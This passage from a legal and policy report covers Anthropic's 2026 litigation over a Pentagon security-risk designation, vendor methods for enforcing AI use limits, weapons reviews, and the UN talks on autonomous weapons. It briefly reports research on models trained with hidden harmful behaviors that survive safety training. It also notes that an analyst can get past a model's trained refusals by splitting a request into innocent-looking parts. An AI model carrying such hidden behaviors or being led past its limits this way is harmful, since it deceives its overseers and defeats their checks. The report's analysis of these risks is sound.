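On March 26, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the first law is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he did not do so in his six identical letters to committees. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

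On the speech claim, Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's final order permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to drop Claude.

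In April the D.C. Circuit cited the war in refusing to suspend the other designation, and in September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

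Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the ruling against Kareem in the kill-list case, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. Her reading seems better, because under the majority's reading a supplier that openly limits how its product works could count as a security risk.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude

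The two courts also described Claude differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model that the department has installed. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing government tasks. In one such case in the California record, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

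Both descriptions can be correct, because Lin was concerned mainly with models already in use and the D.C. Circuit with future ones. The majority wrote that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so it will eventually need a new version trained by Anthropic. The department can test that version and decline to install it, but tests may miss a hidden behavior. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to have hidden harmful behaviors, which survived standard safety training.

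That is a good reason to be wary of every vendor but a weak one for excluding only Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust the company. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use.

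### What remains undecided

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not answered by November 20, and no decision had appeared by early December.

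Anthropic's most promising argument may be that it was denied a fair hearing. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. A month later the panel in Anthropic's case accepted that the company could respond after the department had acted, because it found that the department had needed to act quickly. That finding is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

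The California ruling could also be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of defense contracts, although contractors can use it in their other business.

### What the judges could examine

Anthropic had little trouble establishing standing to sue. It had a letter from Hegseth documenting its designation, whereas Zaidan and Kareem could not establish that the United States had put them on a list. Anthropic could also point to lost business, an injury that a court could remedy by canceling the designation.

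Anthropic sued in California under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. The agency must file the documents behind its decision, and the department put the whole file on the public docket. Lin could therefore compare Michael's memo with sworn evidence about how Claude works, and she found the main concern in the memo unfounded. The act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", so a family from Minab could not use it to demand the target file.

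But the judges reviewed a purchasing decision, not a military operation. Neither ruling examined what Claude had contributed to the capture of Maduro or whether its output was accurate. The war still influenced the D.C. Circuit's April order, which weighed a company's financial losses against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during "an active military conflict", and favored the government.

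### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The part of the contract that OpenAI published permits all lawful purposes, but says the department will not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the existing rules, because the department writes the policy. OpenAI said the contract would hold the department to current standards even if the department later loosened them. That could matter, because Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 in June.

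OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. After public criticism, it announced an amendment prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. This is close to one of the two limits over which the department had just blacklisted Anthropic. The word "intentional" leaves room for dispute, but the department evidently would accept some written limit on surveillance.

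OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". Amodei was criticizing a direct competitor, but the filters' value does depend on whether OpenAI can keep them when the department objects. News reports in February said that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and no exceptions for particular uses have become public.

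### How a vendor enforces a limit

Suppose an analyst gives a model 5,000 phone records and asks which owners meet most often. If the phones belong to Americans, this may be the start of mass surveillance. If they belong to a foreign militia, it is ordinary intelligence work. A vendor has several ways to enforce a limit on such a request:

| Method | How it restricts the customer | What the vendor learns |
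|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The customer promises not to do it, and the vendor can object or end the contract | Only what the customer, a partner or the press reveals |
| Trained refusals | The model declines the request | Nothing directly, unless users complain |
| Automated filters | Separate software scores or blocks requests | Potentially a great deal, if the vendor can read the logs |
| Vendor staff on site | Engineers notice a misuse and object | What the unit lets them see and secrecy rules let them report |

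Anthropic relied on the contract clause for the department's version of Claude. A filter gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The company could therefore have gone years without learning of a breach of the clause.

Trained refusals work without the vendor monitoring users, but the model has only the prompt to go on. The prompt may not show whose phones are in the records, and an analyst could split one suspicious request into several that look innocent. The limit on autonomous weapons is even harder to build into a model. If software sends the model an image and requests the coordinates of a truck, the request can look the same whether the coordinates go to a human or a missile.

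Staff on site could find that out by checking how the system is connected. But their security clearances might bar them from telling headquarters, as may have happened at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. A vendor that hosts the model in its own cloud can also cut off access, as Microsoft did. However, it sees little of what the customer does with the results.

The military has more reason to fear interference from a vendor that is better able to enforce limits on use. Anthropic defended itself in court by proving that it had no access to the department's models, but without access it also could not check whether the department was keeping its promises.

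### How much a vendor can restrain its customer

Anthropic, like any vendor, had the most influence before it signed. It kept its two limits in place for about two years, and its refusal to drop them forced a public argument over uses that officials might otherwise have decided on in private. But its influence depended on how hard it was to replace, and a competitor signed within hours.

By refusing, Anthropic also risked losing far more than the contract was worth. It estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's ruling may reassure other vendors, but Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A smaller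 company might not survive long enough to win in court.

Anthropic's limits would probably have made no difference at Minab. Its terms allowed intelligence analysis, and a target list that people approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. An analyst could have used Claude to summarize the outdated entry on the school without breaking either limit. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, so it was not trying to judge individual strikes.

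People harmed in a strike and their families cannot enforce the contract, which is between the vendor and its customers. Under *Koohi*, an American court would probably also find that the vendor owed them no duty of care. The lawsuits protected Anthropic's speech, reputation and right to compete for government work. If the department broke a use limit and killed someone, Anthropic could complain or withdraw, but it would not have to tell the family what its model had done.

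## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the duty to review new weapons

Anthropic could restrict the US military only through a contract that the military was free to end. A treaty would bind a state's armed forces whichever vendor supplied them. Most states are already required by treaty to check whether new weapons are lawful, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing further rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument by 2028, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding. The drafts so far would not let outsiders inspect a state's software.

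### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, although the US Department of Defense reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

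The lawyers who carry out a review generally work through four questions:

1. Does a treaty already ban or restrict this weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause injuries worse than its military purpose requires?
3. Can troops direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

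The third question is hardest to answer for a drone that finds and attacks artillery by itself. The lawyers would need test results showing how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a gun, and in what terrain. They might approve it for open desert and prohibit its use near farms. Their approval covers only the weapon's expected use, so a commander can still break the law with an approved weapon.

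Each state reviews its own weapons. Britain leaves this to military lawyers in the Ministry of Defence, and the United States leaves it to lawyers in each armed service. Sweden has a delegation that includes medical and technical experts. Researchers have found regular review procedures in a few dozen states at most.

The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and few do. One published example is a US legal opinion from 1990 on open-tip sniper bullets. Publication could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy, but outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a state reviewed the weapon carefully, badly or not at all.

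### Software that changes after its review

A bullet stays the same for decades after its legal review, but a vendor may retrain an AI model every two weeks. If the review takes three months, the lawyers will approve a version about six updates old. They cannot repeat the whole review for every update, but if they never repeat it, their approval will soon apply to software no longer in use.

At the UN talks, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted a *Rolling text* (2025) that recommends a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody has to test an update to find out whether its impact is significant. For example, training a model to recognize guns under snow might also make it worse at recognizing tractors. One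 solution would be to run every version on the same test images and repeat the legal review if the error rate leaves the range the lawyers approved.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to review, because each copy can start to behave differently. The draft therefore recommends that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

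### Is targeting software a means of warfare?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. On the narrow view, a weapon is something that causes harm, and a "means of warfare" is a weapon or the equipment that delivers it. Maven would fall outside both definitions because it puts names and coordinates on a screen, and a person then decides what to do with them. Armies do not send maps or binoculars for legal review, although both help them find targets. Reviewing every program that informs an attack could also overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work.

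The broad view relies on the words "method of warfare", which cover how a force uses its weapons. A force that attacks people because software has ranked them fights differently from one whose analysts choose each name. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, argued in 2021 that states should review decision-support systems because they can influence decisions to attack. Otherwise a state would have to review a missile but not the software used to choose its target.

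The broad view seems better for software that nominates, ranks or locates targets, because the software's design affects whom the force attacks. The duty could cover only such software and exclude maps and weather forecasts. A review of Maven could have covered how the screen displays an entry's age and warnings, though it would not have checked individual entries such as the one on the Minab school.

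A definition that the experts adopted in September 2026 may strengthen the broad view. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review such sensors and programs under Article 36. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari concedes that it is unclear whether anyone intended the definition to cover more.

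### What the experts drafted

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. One of their main disputes was over when a human must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether someone must always oversee the moment of attack, or whether exercising judgment beforehand can be enough, as Directive 3000.09 allows.

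The December 2025 draft allowed both. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should achieve by limiting a weapon's types of targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and by making sure that someone can deactivate it in time. An investigator could easily identify a breach of such limits if, for example, a commander had authorized five attacks within two hours and the weapon carried out a sixth. But each state would set its own numbers.

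On accountability, the draft held that states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to operate the weapons within a responsible human chain of command and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. Because these mechanisms need only be internal, an armed force could meet the requirement by investigating itself and keeping the report secret, as the US military has done so far over Minab.

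Delegates also disagreed about requirements for predictability, traceability and reliability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes complaints that the text had lost agreed language on all three. By August they were in the draft, along with explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some delegations still objected that these were not agreed legal terms.

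The ICRC supported the draft but wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may fail to recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be full of commuters when the weapon detects it in the afternoon.

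The text became weaker in the final week. The United Nations' transcript of the September 3 session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair explaining that he had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He had cut another paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He seems to have meant the clause on investigations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it joined the consensus when the group adopted its report the next day.

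### The November 2026 conference

By September, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the treaty's Review Conference in November open negotiations on a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

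The conference ended on Saturday, November 21, without agreeing to this. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia had said at the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China and Britain were less definite at that meeting. China wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate, and Britain one that kept the consensus together.

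Russia is right that the ban on attacking civilians applies whatever technology a force uses, and a treaty that only repeated it would add little. But existing law does not specify how much testing is enough or which records a force must keep, and investigators in the earlier cases lacked answers on both points. Letting each state decide them for itself would leave the situation as it is.

The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the last one, because the experts must now write an instrument, not only its elements. But the United States and Russia gave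 up little, since either can still block the text or its legal form in 2028.

States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the convention. Canada and others did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced only restrictions. Most of the world joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the forces most likely to use such weapons.

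Even a binding protocol might have little effect on the software in most of the earlier cases. People approved the targets that Maven and Lavender proposed, so neither system by itself fits the experts' definition.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they generally do not bind states. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution called on the Geneva group to complete its text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

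Separate resolutions deal with military AI more broadly. The first, led by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, particularly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A second, in 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The UN is therefore discussing decision support, but in a process much further from producing rules than the talks on autonomous weapons.

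### Could an outsider inspect the software?

The December draft encouraged states to share their weapons review practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and companies' secrets. A traceability requirement would make a force keep better records but would not oblige it to show them to anyone. The ICRC's two additions would not create a right of inspection either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, offers a stronger model. Any party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any location in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if at least 31 members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Inspectors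 give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the state must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.

The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Its staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

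No state has ever requested such an inspection. A government that made a request might have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state might request an inspection in return, and if inspectors found nothing, it could present this as proof of innocence. The United States has weakened the system further with a law that lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. States have instead relied on milder methods, such as the fact-finding missions that went to Syria with its government's consent. The unused power may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure this effect.

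Software would be harder to inspect than a chemical plant:

| Matter | Chemical weapons | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rules | Possessing the weapon at all | Mostly how people configure and use it |
| Physical evidence | Traces that can remain in soil or equipment | None, only logs and saved versions |
| Location | A site with a perimeter | Servers that may be in several countries |
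| Effect of a few days' delay | Staff may struggle to remove every trace | Staff can replace a model in minutes |
| Covering or switching off computers | Usually leaves other evidence | May hide all the evidence |

Some features of the system could still carry over. A software treaty could screen out abusive requests in the same way and require a state that withholds a log to offer other proof. The limit on chemical samples is a useful model because it gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer without revealing a formula. Software inspectors could ask whether a model had nominated a particular building, or whether a warning had appeared on the screen, without seeing the underlying intelligence.

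To trust the answer, they would need to know that nobody had altered the records since the strike. An international body could hold the codes from each state's tamper-evident log without learning anything about the targets. But states that have refused to commit to a binding treaty are unlikely to accept inspections soon.

### Why civilian AI laws do not apply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives outsiders some of the powers missing here. For high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, it requires automatic logs and human oversight. Regulators can demand documents and, in some cases, source code. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation. The EU is phasing these rules in.

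The act does not cover AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to companies as well as armed forces, so a French company that builds targeting software only for the French army needs no approval under the act. If the army later gives the software to the police, the act applies to how the police use it.

EU lawmakers wrote in the act's preamble that they excluded military AI because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and because international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more persuasive if international law had comparable rules on logs and access. Article 36 does not require states to publish their weapons reviews, and the Geneva talks have not yet produced binding rules.

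The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 provides that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention, because the organization's 1949 statute excludes national defense from its work. The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still comply with international law. An intelligence agency could use that exemption for a system like SKYNET even if it never passed the results to an army.
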